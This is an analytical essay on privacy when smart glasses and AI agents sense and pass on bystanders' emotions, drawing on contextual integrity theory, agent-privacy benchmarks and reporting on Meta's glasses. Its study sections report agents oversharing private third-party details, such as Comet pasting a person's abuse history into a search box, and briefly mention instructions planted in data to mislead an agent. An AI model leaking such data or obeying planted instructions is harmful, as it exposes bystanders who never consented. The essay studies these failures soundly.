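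A filter that checks only typed text will miss both kinds of behaviour, and one that looks for exact words will miss the implicit disclosures.

The study used 180 tasks across two sites, with 30 per site in each of three styles: a chat history, a forwarded email and a direct request. Two agent frameworks, Browser-Use and AutoGen, each ran the tasks with three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini), for 1,080 runs in total. GPT-4o mini judged each step.

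Every combination tested overshared. On Amazon, Browser-Use with GPT-4o made 905 explicit disclosures through behaviour and 182 through typed text across its 90 tasks. The paper's headline claim that behaviour outweighs content five to one comes from these figures. The agent also made 325 implicit disclosures in text and only 45 through behaviour, so the overall ratio is less than two to one. The balance also depends on the site and the software. On eBay, the same agent made more explicit disclosures by typing (58) than by clicking (28), while AutoGen made far more by clicking (342) than by typing (46).

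Roh and colleagues also calculated the number of disclosures per action. In the direct requests on Amazon, Browser-Use with GPT-4o made 371 explicit behavioural disclosures in 593 actions, a rate of 0.63. AutoGen's rate was 1.03. The rate can exceed 1 because one click can disclose several facts. Some of the paper's rates differ between its tables and captions, so the counts are safer to rely on.

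The counts somewhat overstate the problem. Many of the unnecessary facts were not very sensitive, such as a preference for Bluetooth or premium brands, and the models mostly left unneeded health details out of their searches. The judging model was also given the agent's stated next goal, which Amazon could not see, so it may have inferred more from a click than a website would.

Some disclosures were serious, though. The team tried ten prompts by hand on three commercial products. Brave AI Browsing and ChatGPT Atlas disclosed nothing unnecessary. Perplexity Comet pasted a whole forwarded email into the search box of a therapist directory, including the person's name, history of abuse, medication and employer. The email also mentioned that the person's father had been in prison, so Comet exposed information about the father, who had no part in the task.

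In a small trial with 13 invented shoppers, telling the agent not to use irrelevant information raised its oversharing rate from 58.9% to 86.0%, perhaps because the instruction drew the model's attention to that information. Removing the irrelevant facts before the agent started worked much better and also raised task success by up to 17.9 percentage points.

### Tests of messages, memory and groups

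Shopping sites are quite different from a handover note. Later tests are more similar to one because they examine what agents write to people and retrieve from memory.

*FORGETMENOT* (2026) had Gemini send emails after it had built up memories of a user. Gemini leaked 59 personal facts at least once, 71% of those tested, and the overall leakage rate was 31.9%. The conversations that led to the emails had not explicitly supplied these facts, which included a miscarriage, heavy drinking, and a coming out that led to estrangement from the family. Gemini also passed on relatives' names, but it leaked only 10% of identifiers. The test was a proof of concept with one company's assistant. It counted the email recipient as the third party, so most of the exposed facts were about the user.

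Without explicit safeguards, the personalised assistants in *PrivacyBench* (2025) leaked secrets in 15.80% of conversations. Differences between the tests probably explain the large gap between the two figures at least as much as differences between the assistants do, since the tests used different secrets and different rules for counting a leak.

*AgentCIScope* (2026) similarly found that agents were much better at withholding explicit identifiers, such as credit card numbers, than contextual details, such as a person's preferences. Its opening example is the closest to Ben's case. A human resources employee asks an agent based on GPT-6 Astra, one of the most capable models of 2026, to send an update about a job candidate using Gmail and Google Docs, and the agent violates the norms for passing on such information. The candidate, like Ben, isn't the user. "Ben is anxious" is also a contextual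 detail, with no digits or standard format for a filter to recognise.

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested agents that operate email, calendars and to-do lists, and targeted three common failures. An agent may pick up a private item stored next to the one it needs, include far too much in response to a vague request, or send appropriate content to the wrong person. Any of these could put the sentence about Ben in the handover note. It may be stored beside the project notes, "write up where things stand" is a vague request, and a reminder that was harmless for Ana to see is no longer harmless when their manager reads it.

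An AI's reply might reveal a bystander's emotion even if it doesn't state it. *InferPriv* (2026) examines replies to third parties that let the reader infer a private fact without stating it. A manager who reads "I'd give Ben the easier half of the presentation" could learn almost as much as if the reply had called Ben "anxious".

Discretion is harder in a group because every disclosure has to be appropriate for everyone present. *MuPPET* (2026) tests assistants in groups, and *PrivacyFlow* (2026) reports that it found substantially more leakage there. *Loose Lips* (2026) introduces a benchmark for how the prompt, the model and the number of turns affect leakage when agents talk to each other.

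Some designs have assistants exchange information on purpose. In *Listening Alone, Understanding Together*, Basu and Ranganathan (2026) propose that each assistant record only its owner's speech and ask the other person's assistant for missing context, under rules based on the two people's relationship. This would be an improvement for Ben, because his voice would stay out of Ana's recording. But if his assistant had stored a judgment about his mood, he would depend on those rules to keep that judgment from Ana's assistant.

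### Wearables, first-person video and the missing test

The best evidence on wearable data comes from Kodathala and colleagues, who gave nine models access to synthetic sleep, heart-rate and exercise records. In the runs that tested privacy, agents leaked private data 55.0% of the time when the prompt contained the whole record, and 23.7% of the time when they had tools that could fetch anything in it. With a broker that the researchers built, which releases only a short computed answer, data leaked in 1 of 300 runs. One scenario planted instructions in the data to mislead the agent, so these are not rates for ordinary use.

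They also distinguish exposure (the personal data that enters the model) from leakage (the data that comes out where it shouldn't). A handover note that never mentions Ben would not count as a leak, even if the assistant had loaded a month of his pulse readings to write it. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company has still received those readings.

No test seems to store a camera's reading of a bystander's emotion in an agent's memory and check who eventually receives it. Work on first-person and everyday video concentrates on other steps. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (2025) measures what vision-language models can infer from everyday personal videos, and *EgoVeil* (2026) deals with privacy reasoning for video from the wearer's viewpoint.

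| Test | Whose data? | Does it cover emotion? |
|---|---|---|
| Roh and colleagues | Mostly the user's; some prompts include a friend's or relative's details | No sensing; a few written mentions, such as anxiety |
| *FORGETMENOT* | The user's, with some facts about family | No readings, but painful life events |
| *AgentCIScope* | Includes a third party, the job candidate | Not in its main example |
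| Kodathala and colleagues | The user's own wearable records | Heart rate and sleep, without emotion labels |
| *Can Agents Relive Past Experiences?* | Simulated memories | Yes, but it does not measure leaks |

The results for the step from memory to message should carry over fairly well, because by then the emotion reading of Ben is just a sentence, and the model handles it like any other sentence about a person. The percentages carry over much less well, because researchers filled these prompts and memories with private facts to see what would come out. An assistant that has learned to guard its user's secrets may be less careful with information about the people its user mentions. The risk to Ben could therefore be greater than the tests suggest, but the tests don't settle this.

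### Uploads and human reviewers

Even if an AI assistant never overshares, the company that runs it still has the data. The assistant in Meta's glasses processes speech, text, images and sometimes video to work. The Decoder reports that users cannot turn this processing off and that Meta can share the data with third parties. When a wearer asks the assistant about a menu, a bystander's face or voice can therefore reach Meta too.

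UploadVR explains that the glasses may mistakenly detect the phrase "Hey Meta" and capture a frame when the wearer hasn't asked anything. With Live AI, a feature for continuous conversation that was available in the United States and Canada, they can also capture video clips this way.

In February 2026, the Swedish newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten* reported that workers at Sama, a company in Nairobi that labelled data for Meta, said they had seen bank details and people undressing, using the toilet and having sex in some of this footage. One worker said, "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies". *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses* (Gioino, 2026) describes a case in which glasses left on a bedside table filmed the wearer's partner, who had never agreed to be filmed.

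Meta replied that it sometimes uses contractors to review what people share with its AI, as its privacy policy says, and that it filters the data first to protect privacy. If the workers' accounts are right, the filter did not catch everything. Less than two months after the investigation, Meta ended its contract with Sama, which issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards. Regulators in the UK and Kenya opened investigations.

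Gioino attributes the reviewed footage to wearers who had opted in to sharing data for AI training. They are only some of the assistant's users, but that doesn't help the partner on the bed, because the wearer chose for both of them.

The press accounts describe workers labelling objects and scenes, but none describes workers being asked to judge feelings. But another program could later use footage of Ben's face to estimate his pulse or expression, and a reviewer can form an opinion of his mood just by watching.

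### Reuse for training

The Nairobi workers labelled footage to train Meta's AI to interpret what the glasses record. In its reply to a lawsuit, Meta confirmed the general practice, saying that, to improve its products, it may review data from people who use Meta AI. The lawsuit began in March 2026 on behalf of buyers of the glasses. *'Feeding the beast'* (Hong, 2026) reports that on 31 August the plaintiffs expanded it to cover people whom the glasses had recorded without their knowledge.

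According to the amended complaint, even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be recorded cannot have agreed to storage, human inspection and training, because Meta never told bystanders about them. Meta disputes the allegations, on which no court has ruled, and says it takes steps to remove identifying information. Whatever the courts decide, the factual point seems sound, because someone who agrees to be filmed by a friend is probably thinking of a holiday video.

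If a model has already been trained on a clip of Ben, Ana can't undo that training by deleting the clip from her account. The model probably won't contain a retrievable sentence like "Ben is anxious", so training is a less personal route than the handover note. But his face may have helped a company build a better system for reading faces, and he has no practical way to find out.

### Employers, insurers and police

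An employer that supplies the glasses and administers the accounts may be able to open the assistant's stored notes, much as it can open work email, and so could learn about Ben without a handover note.

An insurer could obtain records if an app's terms allowed sharing or sale, or if Ben were in a dispute, such as one about stress at work, and the other side demanded evidence. Police could bring a court order to the maker or ask Ana, who might agree to share the records. Police can also be users themselves, and Gioino mentions reports that agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, wore Meta's glasses in the field.

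The reporting on Meta's glasses documents contractors seeing footage, but does not describe insurers or police obtaining anyone's emotional data. Insurers and police could obtain such data, and how likely that is depends largely on what the maker keeps. For example, a pulse reading that the glasses discard after five seconds can't be used in a court case two years later.

### How a face becomes a name

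A log entry such as "man in blue shirt, pulse 104" is of little use to an employer or insurer until someone attaches a name. Wearers can name people they know, but strangers have usually had some protection because wearers don't know who they are. In 2026, journalists found that Meta had built much of the software needed for wearers to identify strangers.

On 4 June, *WIRED* reported that the companion app for Meta's glasses contained code for an unreleased face-recognition feature known internally as NameTag. *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) noted that the feature did not appear to be active, but its core parts had been in the app since January. The app was on more than 50 million phones, according to The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*.

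NameTag used three AI models. The first detected a face in the picture, the second cropped it, and the third encoded it as a biometric signature, a set of numbers describing the face. The app would then compare the signature with a database on the phone and show a "Person recognised" alert if it found a match.

These systems generally accept a match when two signatures are similar enough, so they sometimes identify the wrong person, and an emotion label could end up in the file of someone who wasn't in the room. Suppose comparing two different people produces a false match once in 10,000 times. If a system compares a stranger's face with those of 1,000 people in a database and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

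*WIRED* found that the app would also crop and index the faces of people it did not recognise and store them on the phone for later processing, which would make it possible to name them retroactively. Suppose Ana's glasses record the same stranger at three lunches and save "pulse 104, tight voice" each time under "unknown face 17". If she later adds a contact called Ben with a matching photograph, all three entries can be linked to him, including those from before she knew his name. Nothing in the reports indicates that NameTag handled emotions, but emotion sensing and face recognition would only need to share an index.

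Meta removed nearly all of the code on 5 June, a day after the article. Its spokesperson had first said that "the feature does not exist", and later called it "purely exploratory" and said no final decision had been made. Meta did not say why it had removed the code or whether it had planned to before the story. According to The Next Web, the company declined to answer ten questions, including how long the app kept unrecognised faces and whether it would ever send them to Meta's servers.

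The removal doesn't show that Meta has abandoned the idea. A letter from US senators, published by Senator Markey's office, quotes an internal memo that recommended launching when likely critics would be busy with "other concerns". In September, a proposed class action accused Meta of training and testing NameTag on Facebook and Instagram photographs of users and non-users, according to Sumsub (2026), an identity-verification company. If this is true, Meta used some people's faces to develop the system before any glasses had captured them.

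## When is it wrong to pass such data on?

Ana's assistant could send "Ben is anxious" to Ben's manager, his doctor or an insurer, but few people would find all three messages equally acceptable. For about two decades, privacy researchers have explained such differences with contextual integrity, a standard for gathering and spreading information that Nissenbaum (2004) set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*.

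### Contextual integrity

In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information from one party to another. Most flows are harmless or useful. Patients can describe their symptoms to doctors and tenants can show landlords their finances without losing privacy, because the information goes where people in that setting rightly expect it to go.

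These settings, or contexts, are areas of social life such as healthcare, education, work and friendship. Each has its own roles, activities and purposes, and its own norms about who may learn what. The same place can be used for different contexts. If Ana and Ben had lunch at a canteen table on Monday and a formal appraisal at the same table on Tuesday, different norms would apply.

To compare a flow with the norms, one has to specify its subject (the person the information is about), sender, recipient, type of information and transmission principle (the condition under which the information may pass). That condition can be consent, but information can also pass in confidence, by legal duty, for money, or on a reciprocal basis, so that each side learns about the other. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, gives the example of a mortgage application, in which a credit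 bureau may send a report to the bank because the applicant has signed a waiver.

| | Mortgage application | What Ben expects at lunch | The handover note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The applicant | Ben, as a companion | Ben, as an employee |
| Sender | The credit bureau | Ben himself | Ana's assistant, in her name |
| Recipient | The bank | Ana | The manager |
| Type of information | Credit history | How he seems that day | A lasting label for his state of mind |
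| Transmission principle | With a signed waiver | In confidence, and with Ana just as visible to him | Without his knowledge |

If a flow breaks the norms, Nissenbaum presumes that it is wrong, but the presumption can be overturned, because many new flows are better than the ones they replace. The next stage is to weigh the effects of the new flow on three things:

- the interests of everyone affected, including who gains, who loses and who ends up with more power
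- rights and values such as fairness, autonomy and freedom of speech
- the purposes of the setting itself

Most privacy debates cover interests and rights. Nissenbaum adds the purposes of the setting, and her main example is medical confidentiality. Confidentiality spares patients embarrassment and keeps healthcare working. Patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away, and then other people's health suffers too. The same purposes can count against a patient's wishes, for instance when a doctor has to report an infectious disease to public health officials.

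### Judging the handover note

In every row of the table, the handover note departs from what Ben expected at lunch. Even the subject changes, since the note describes him as an employee. Nissenbaum concedes that informal gatherings like lunch have far fewer explicit norms than a court or a hospital, but the norm that matters here is familiar. People get angry when a good friend tells others about their troubled marriage, even though they told the friend about it themselves.

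The note's possible harms also outweigh its benefits. Ben could lose an interesting project or a promotion, and Ana could lose a friend. The manager gains very little, because a fast pulse and a tight voice are weak evidence of anxiety. The note is unfair to Ben because he can't answer a claim he doesn't know about, and it gives an advantage to someone who already has power over him.

It also works against the purposes of both settings. Friends need to be able to look worried in front of each other without consequences at work. A handover note is meant to explain where a project stands, and Ben's mood at lunch isn't part of that. If colleagues find out that their assistants report their moods at lunch, some of them will pretend to be cheerful or eat alone, much as the patients Nissenbaum describes lie to their doctors, and the manager would then know even less about how the team is doing.

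Passing on a label can break a norm even if the label is correct, because accuracy is not one of the five parameters. Accuracy matters only for the effects, and a false label is worse because it can harm Ben without informing anybody.

### Other recipients, and an emergency

Suppose Ana's glasses show "pulse 104" only to her during lunch and never store it. The recipient is now the person Ben chose to sit with, but the type of information is still new, because friends don't normally know each other's pulse. If Ana would only use the reading to ask whether he is all right, the harm is small, and telling him about the feature would remove most of it. But if the glasses send the video to their maker for analysis, the maker is a recipient too.

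A doctor is a more suitable recipient than a manager, since doctors have a duty of confidentiality and a reason to care about a fast pulse. Ana does nothing wrong if she forwards the reading to Ben's doctor at his request. If her assistant forwards it unasked, the transmission principle is wrong even though the recipient is suitable, because patients normally decide what to tell their doctors. The message would probably do little damage, but Ben could still fairly complain.

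An insurer is probably the worst of these recipients. It could use the label to charge Ben more or to dispute a claim, so its interests conflict directly with his. Such a message also seems to serve no purpose of a lunch between colleagues. Ben might have agreed to send an insurer some health data, but that would be a separate flow with its own conditions.

Now suppose Ben collapses at the table. Ana's assistant calls an ambulance and tells the crew his last pulse reading and when he lost consciousness. Ben hasn't consented, but almost nobody would say this wrongs him. People generally expect others to share what a rescuer needs, so sharing this data may not break a norm, and if it does, his interest in staying alive easily outweighs the breach. The exception is narrow, though, and doesn't cover telling the manager or passing on a guess about Ben's mood.

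It also requires actual danger. A pulse of 104 and a tight voice are not an emergency. Most distress alerts would be false, so an assistant that contacted someone after every alert would mostly expose people who were fine.

### A worked case: the shopping mall

Sedenberg and colleagues applied contextual integrity to a place where people have no relationship with whoever is sensing them. They imagined an American shopping mall with infrared cameras that measure body temperature, wireless devices that pick up heartbeats, and video cameras that analyse pupils, faces and emotions. They based this hypothetical scenario on real prototypes and pilot projects, and drew on earlier studies of what people expect from cameras in public.

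They began with the people involved. The customers are the subjects, meaning the people whose emotions are read. The mall's operators, security guards, shop workers and other customers might all collect data. The recipients include all of these people, plus outside companies that store or process the readings.

Next they compared the types of information. A mall without such sensors already records video and can track phones, and customers who buy something give their name and card number. The new sensors would add heart rate, breathing, temperature and pupil size, from which someone could infer excitement, stress or illness.

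The conditions of transmission change the most:

| | Mall with ordinary cameras | Mall with remote body sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Can customers notice? | Usually, because cameras are visible and signs are common | Often not, because some sensors don't look like sensors or need no line of sight |
| When do they give up personal details? | Mainly when they buy something | Whenever they are within range |
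| Can others check their feelings? | People can interpret body language but not measure it | Sensors produce a measurement, so customers may lose "plausible deniability" |
| Who gets the data? | People expect security staff, employees, owners and the police | Outside analysts as well, possibly on a permanent basis |
| At what level do shops use it? | Mostly for all customers or broad groups | For individuals, with profiles that grow over time |

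The loss of deniability is probably the most useful finding for other cases. Someone who looks upset in a shop can say "I'm fine", and polite people will leave it at that. This works because nobody can prove the person is upset, but a sensor reading seems to prove it, even when the reading is wrong.

Sedenberg and colleagues conclude that the sensors would disrupt existing norms and probably cause new kinds of harm. They analyze the norms much more thoroughly than they weigh the effects, and they don't compare the benefits to shops or customers with the harms. Their analysis therefore shows that the sensors need a justification, but it doesn't show that none exists.

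### The argument from public display

A shop owner might reply that customers walk around with their feelings on their faces and that sales staff have always read them. This is the best general defence of emotion sensing, and it has three premises:

1. People show their feelings in public.
2. Other people may read those feelings without asking.
3. A machine only does what an attentive person would do.

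If all three are true, it is acceptable to use a machine to read people's feelings without asking them. The argument is stronger when the user has difficulty reading faces, as many autistic people do. Suppose most people at a table can see that Ben looks tense, but Ana can't. Glasses that show her this seem to give her only information that most of the others already have, and it would be harsh to forbid them.

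People show some feelings in public by smiling, frowning or raising their voices, but no companion could have seen that Ben's pulse was 104. Sedenberg and colleagues add that some expressions are too brief or subtle for the naked eye. They also point out that people have little control over many of these signals, so it is misleading to say that Ben "displayed" his heartbeat. A defender of sensing can give up these hidden signals and still defend reading ordinary expressions.

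The premise that others may read those expressions freely is roughly true of noticing them, but manners limit even that. Someone who takes a phone call in company tends to turn away, while the others busy themselves and act as if they can't hear, according to research that Sedenberg and colleagues cite. People who see a stranger crying on a train may offer a tissue or look away, but they aren't supposed to stare, take notes or call the stranger's employer. Tears may have evolved to win sympathy from people within a few feet, in which case a recording exposes them to people far outside the audience they evolved for.

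The claim that a machine only does what a person would do is the weakest of the three. Nissenbaum has long argued against the similar idea that people have no privacy interest in anything others can see. She points out that people can look back at a passer-by who is watching them but can't see who is watching through a video camera, so information no longer flows both ways. She also argues that a company that records what is in someone's shopping trolley on ten days learns things that ten people who each glance into it on a different day do not.

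Permanence and scale matter even more for feelings, which people expect to fade. Ana will probably forget within a week how Ben looked, but the reading will still be in a log. If a thousand wearers each walked past 50 people a day, the maker of their glasses could receive 50,000 readings daily, far more than any attentive person could notice.

A defender could answer that the problem is recording emotions, not reading them, so a device that stores nothing should be acceptable. That seems right, and the case for such a device is fairly convincing. Glasses that interpret visible expressions, show the result only to their user and then delete it do roughly what a perceptive friend does by whispering "I think he's upset". If Ana can't read faces, the glasses also serve the purpose of the conversation, because Ben presumably wants her to understand him.

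Even this version holds only if the glasses are right more often than the user's own guesses, which is uncertain given the poor results for unfamiliar faces. Ana's disability would be a good reason for her to know how Ben seems, but it wouldn't justify measuring his pulse, keeping a file on him, or telling the manager or anyone else, because she needs none of these to follow a conversation.

### Is drawing an inference a flow?

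Suppose Ben agrees to appear in Ana's holiday video, and months later her assistant infers from the clip that he was anxious. Nobody has recorded him again and nothing has left the device, so it isn't obvious that any information has flowed.

Nissenbaum describes data as a food chain, in which someone derives higher-order information from lower-order information. Her best-known example is the department store Target, which analysed purchases to identify pregnant customers. Customers knew the store recorded their purchases, but many were shocked that it could work out a pregnancy from them. Nissenbaum argues that holding purchase data legitimately does not entitle a company to every conclusion it can draw from the data. Companies often reason that it does, which she says is "to confuse what is possible with what is morally defensible".

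In her view, permission to use data does not extend to new information inferred from it, just as permission to buy fertiliser does not extend to making a bomb with it. Each new type of information needs its own assessment, however clever or sound the reasoning that produced it. So Ben's agreement to a holiday video does not determine whether it is acceptable to label him "anxious". If Ana or the glasses' maker can read that label, someone has learned something about Ben that he did not tell them, and it makes sense to call this a flow even though no one sent a message.

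People draw conclusions about each other all the time, and Ana does not wrong Ben by noticing that he looks tense. Her impression stays in her head, but the assistant stores its conclusion where other people and programs can retrieve it.

A label is harder to classify if a program calculates it and deletes it before anyone sees it. Nissenbaum describes recipients by social roles such as doctor or friend, and software hardly has such a role yet, so the label has no obvious recipient. But if the program acts on the label, perhaps by advising Ana to press Ben for a decision while he is nervous, that action needs a justification whether or not the label's use counts as a flow of information.

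Raw signals cause the opposite difficulty. Nissenbaum calls them data primitives and compares them to a mark in wet sand, which someone has to interpret before it becomes a footprint, and then perhaps an escaped prisoner's footprint. Norms apply to information that people understand, and there is no norm about tiny changes in the green value of a patch of pixels. A company can therefore collect such signals without seeming to break any norm, although they contain Ben's pulse. Nissenbaum admits that this is a serious challenge to her theory. A partial answer is to restrict the raw material because of what people can make from it. She notes that the US government proposed requiring large buyers of ammonium nitrate fertiliser to register, and similar reasoning could justify stricter limits on close-up video of faces.

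Jenkins and colleagues add that an agent can obtain sensitive information without any sensor. If it suggests a run and the user declines, the refusal may reveal something about the user's physical state. Lists of sensitive data types will not cover such cases, because the data becomes sensitive only when someone draws an inference from it.

### Can a reading that identifies nobody wrong anyone?

A shop camera that records "customer at till 3, excited" stores no name. The theory concerns personal information about a subject, so it might seem that nobody has grounds to complain if the subject can't be identified.

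Passing on emotional data can harm people even when it doesn't name them. A salesperson who sees the word "excited" on a screen can withhold a discount from the customer at the till without knowing their name. Sedenberg and colleagues point out that a raised heart rate can reveal someone's reaction in real time even if it couldn't identify them. They distinguish informational privacy from decisional privacy, which is freedom from interference in one's choices, and psychological privacy, which protects one's inner life. The customer may keep some informational privacy but lose decisional and psychological privacy.

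Categories can have a similar effect. Nissenbaum describes how data brokers invented the label "rural everlasting" for older, less educated country people with little money, and how the label affected the offers they received. A label such as "easily flustered" could work similarly, and it might be linked to a device or account without anyone learning the person's name.

Statistics about a large crowd are harder to object to. If a theatre learns only that 60% of an audience of 800 smiled during the second act, it is difficult to say who has been wronged, provided the system really discards the individual readings. But in a team of four, a report that "one person seemed distressed" is hardly anonymous.

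### Privacy as control

The main rival to contextual integrity is the view that privacy is, in the legal philosopher Charles Fried's words, "the control we have over information about ourselves" (quoted in Shmatikov's lecture slides in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*). On this view, whether it is wrong to pass on Ben's data depends only on whether he has agreed to it.

This is attractive because it is simple, gives the decision to the person with the most at stake, and allows for people who don't mind what others would hate. It also lets us judge the handover note wrong without first debating the purposes of lunch.

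But the control account forbids some acceptable disclosures and permits some wrong ones. Taken strictly, it forbids Ana from telling the ambulance crew about Ben's pulse while he is unconscious. Yet if Ben signs an employment contract with a clause about "wellbeing analytics" because he needs the job, the account gives little further reason to object to his manager reading his mood. In *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum (2010) therefore denies that privacy is a right to control information at all. For her, the subject's control is only one transmission principle among many, and she thinks the control account wrongly equates it with the whole of privacy.

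Consent also requires understanding. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that clearer privacy policies cannot fix the usual model of notice and consent, because that model depends on people understanding every relevant fact when they agree. Ben would have to foresee that his pulse can be measured from a video of his face, that software might infer his mood from his pulse, and that an agent might pass that inference on. A defender of control could reply that we should improve consent rather than adopt a different theory. That is a reasonable answer for the buyer of a device, who at least sees the terms, but bystanders usually aren't shown any.

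### Why a user cannot consent for a bystander

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a September paper on assistants that act without waiting for instructions, argues that a user cannot consent on behalf of colleagues, family members, visitors or bystanders. On this view, Ana cannot answer for the people around her, even when they can't be asked, though she accepted the terms, chose the settings and wears the glasses.

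This follows from Ferreira's view that an assistant acts under a mandate, a revocable authorisation from the person it serves, and that this person can only hand over authority that he or she has. Ana may let her assistant read her calendar because it is hers. But Ben has never given her any authority over information about his feelings, so she can't give her assistant any.

Some people can consent for others. Nissenbaum mentions parents and legal guardians, whose consent can be a transmission principle in its own right. But guardians have a recognised role and a duty to act in the other person's interest. Ana has neither, and her interests may conflict with Ben's, since she, not Ben, benefits from a more helpful assistant.

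Even Ben's own consent, "Sure, film me," covers only recording, not inferring his emotions or passing that data on. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a paper on smart glasses, separates capturing, inferring, storing and sharing, and notes that the wearer's consent does not automatically authorise any of them for other people. In a survey described in *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), bystanders' preferences about awareness and consent also differed between recording, identification and inference.

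*When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) presents an assistant that continuously listens to conversations on behalf of one wearer. The paper acknowledges that the other speakers have not consented and cannot see or query the system's profile of the wearer, which includes names and relationships. False alarms also interrupt everyone in the conversation. The researchers tested the system on old recordings of meetings whose participants had consented to research on meetings, but not to a study that used their remarks to trigger someone else's assistant. They say that anyone who deploys the system must get consent from non-users.

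Withdrawing consent may be just as difficult. Jenkins and colleagues warn that when agents pass tasks to one another, a user's withdrawal may not reach all of them, and some may already have stored the data. They also ask, without answering, whose consent should govern effects on bystanders who never dealt with the agent. If Ben changed his mind after lunch, he would first have to find out which programs had received the label.

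### Objections to contextual integrity

Open criticism of the theory seems uncommon. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* reports finding no dissenters among scientists who discuss it. But there are serious objections, and Nissenbaum raises several herself.

One objection is that the theory favours existing norms, which may be bad ones that have lasted because they suit powerful people. If employers monitor moods for long enough, mood monitoring could become normal at work, and the handover note would no longer break a norm. Nissenbaum replies that we should presume in favour of existing norms because they often represent a settled compromise between many interests, but that by weighing the effects we can identify bad norms as well as bad innovations.

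The reply works in principle, but the weighing depends on how one defines the purposes of a setting, and Nissenbaum admits that these are often the most disputed part. A manager could sincerely say that looking after employees is one of the purposes of work, and that knowing Ben is anxious helps with that. One can answer that people hide their troubles from a boss who secretly collects information about them, but that is a claim about behavior, which the theory can't establish without evidence.

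Norms also change because people get used to things. Sedenberg and colleagues recount that when portable cameras first became popular, some beach resorts banned them, and so did the Washington Monument for a time. A ban at the monument would seem absurd now. This history doesn't show whether people came to see that the cameras were harmless or just stopped objecting. The same doubt will apply if emotion sensing becomes normal.

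Another objection is that AI agents do not have settled norms yet. One agent can work across several settings at once, turn a single instruction into actions on many services, and help shape the norms people will later use to judge it. In response, some of the experts in Jenkins and colleagues' workshop wanted to discard contextual integrity and start again, while others thought its basic idea was sound but that researchers would have to apply it differently.

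Nissenbaum answers that a new flow can be assessed without a precedent, by describing its five parameters and then examining its effects on interests, values and purposes. This loses the quick verdict that a clear norm gives, but rival theories don't offer one either. The objection is also weaker in Ben's case, because telling the boss what a colleague was like at lunch has long been considered wrong, and software has only made it easier to do by accident. There is very little precedent, however, for Ana's assistant negotiating with Ben's assistant about what each may reveal.

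The five parameters may also need a sixth, the use of the information. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add it, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. Emotional data is a good reason to add it, because the same manager could use the same sentence to lighten Ben's workload or to pass him over for promotion, and the five parameters would be identical in both cases.

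### What people accept when an agent does the telling

If norms are central to the theory, it helps to know what people accept. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a survey experiment with 169 adults in the United States. They used 60 scenarios in which someone breaks a recognised norm by sharing private information, such as telling a mutual friend about another friend's recent trauma. For each scenario they wrote nine versions of the message, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identification. In one scenario, the vaguest version began "A friend of mine", and the most identifying versions named the friend.

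Each participant took the role of sender, subject or recipient throughout. Three of the six groups read that a person was sending the message, and the other three read that the sender's AI agent was sending it automatically. Participants judged about ten scenarios each and marked every version of each scenario as acceptable or not, which gave 1,650 sets of nine answers.

Participants rejected every version in only 13% of those sets and accepted every version in 15%. In the rest, they accepted some versions but not others, although all the scenarios broke a norm. One participant, in the role of the person who had been through the trauma, accepted the general messages and refused the detailed ones. The wording of a message can therefore matter, as well as whether anyone sends it.

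Names mattered most when the message was about somebody other than the sender. In the researchers' model, acceptance was roughly 70% for messages that did not identify the person. When messages identified the person, acceptance ranged from about 25% among people with a fairly low need for privacy to 15% among those with a fairly high one. "Ben is anxious" gives almost no detail, but it names him, so it falls into the group that people disliked most.

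The results for the different roles were less dramatic than one might expect:

| Role, when the information is about someone else | Result |
|---|---|
| Senders | Acceptance fell steeply as messages became more identifying |
| Subjects | No significant difference from senders |
| Recipients | Acceptance also fell, but less steeply |

Even if Ana sincerely imagined herself in Ben's place, her answer would be a poor guide to his. Subjects were not stricter than senders overall, but individuals often disagreed. Two people with the same role in the same scenario, and with the same kind of sender, gave the same answer on only 59% of the messages, or a little over five of the nine. Answering by coin toss would produce 50% agreement.

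People were not significantly less willing to accept messages overall when an AI agent sent them, but they were more sensitive to names. When the message was about someone else, recipients' acceptance of the three fully identifying versions was 13 to 15 percentage points lower if an agent sent it, while their acceptance of the more detailed but anonymous versions was 14 to 16 points higher. Subjects showed no significant change on any single version. These comparisons came from an exploratory analysis, so they are less certain than the main results.

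The participants judged written examples, and people may react more strongly when they discover that a real assistant has talked about them. The scenarios also concerned facts that the sender already knew, whereas Ben's label came from a sensor. The study did not test whether people would be stricter about a feeling they never expressed, or more relaxed because the label is only a guess. Ben's case does fit one of Guo and colleagues' conclusions, that an agent's user should not have sole authority over where the boundary lies when the information is about somebody else, especially if the stakes are high.

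## What harm and what benefit follow, and who bears each?

Passing on a bystander's feelings can break a norm without hurting anyone, so harm has to be shown separately, and there is little evidence of it. There seems to be no publicly documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which a wearable or an AI agent read a bystander's emotions and someone then used the reading against that person. The cases that journalists and regulators have described mostly concern organisations, and many were trials of the technology. One of the few official findings, from 2022, was against Hungary's Budapest Bank for analysing the emotions of people who phoned it.

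This doesn't show that bystanders are safe, because people can't complain about a reading they never learn about. Georgia Tech researcher Noura Howell says emotion AI has quietly shaped decisions in hiring, education, mental health and public safety, although most people don't know it exists (Georgia Tech, 2025). If Ben lost a project because of the handover note, he would probably blame his own performance.

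### Acting on a wrong reading

The simplest harm occurs when someone believes a wrong label and acts on it. The manager reads "Ben is anxious", gives the client presentation to somebody else and doesn't explain why. Ben notices that he is getting duller work, starts to worry, and really does look anxious at the next meeting, so the label seems to the manager to have been right. Labeling a frightened person "calm" can also do harm, because others may then think the person doesn't need help.

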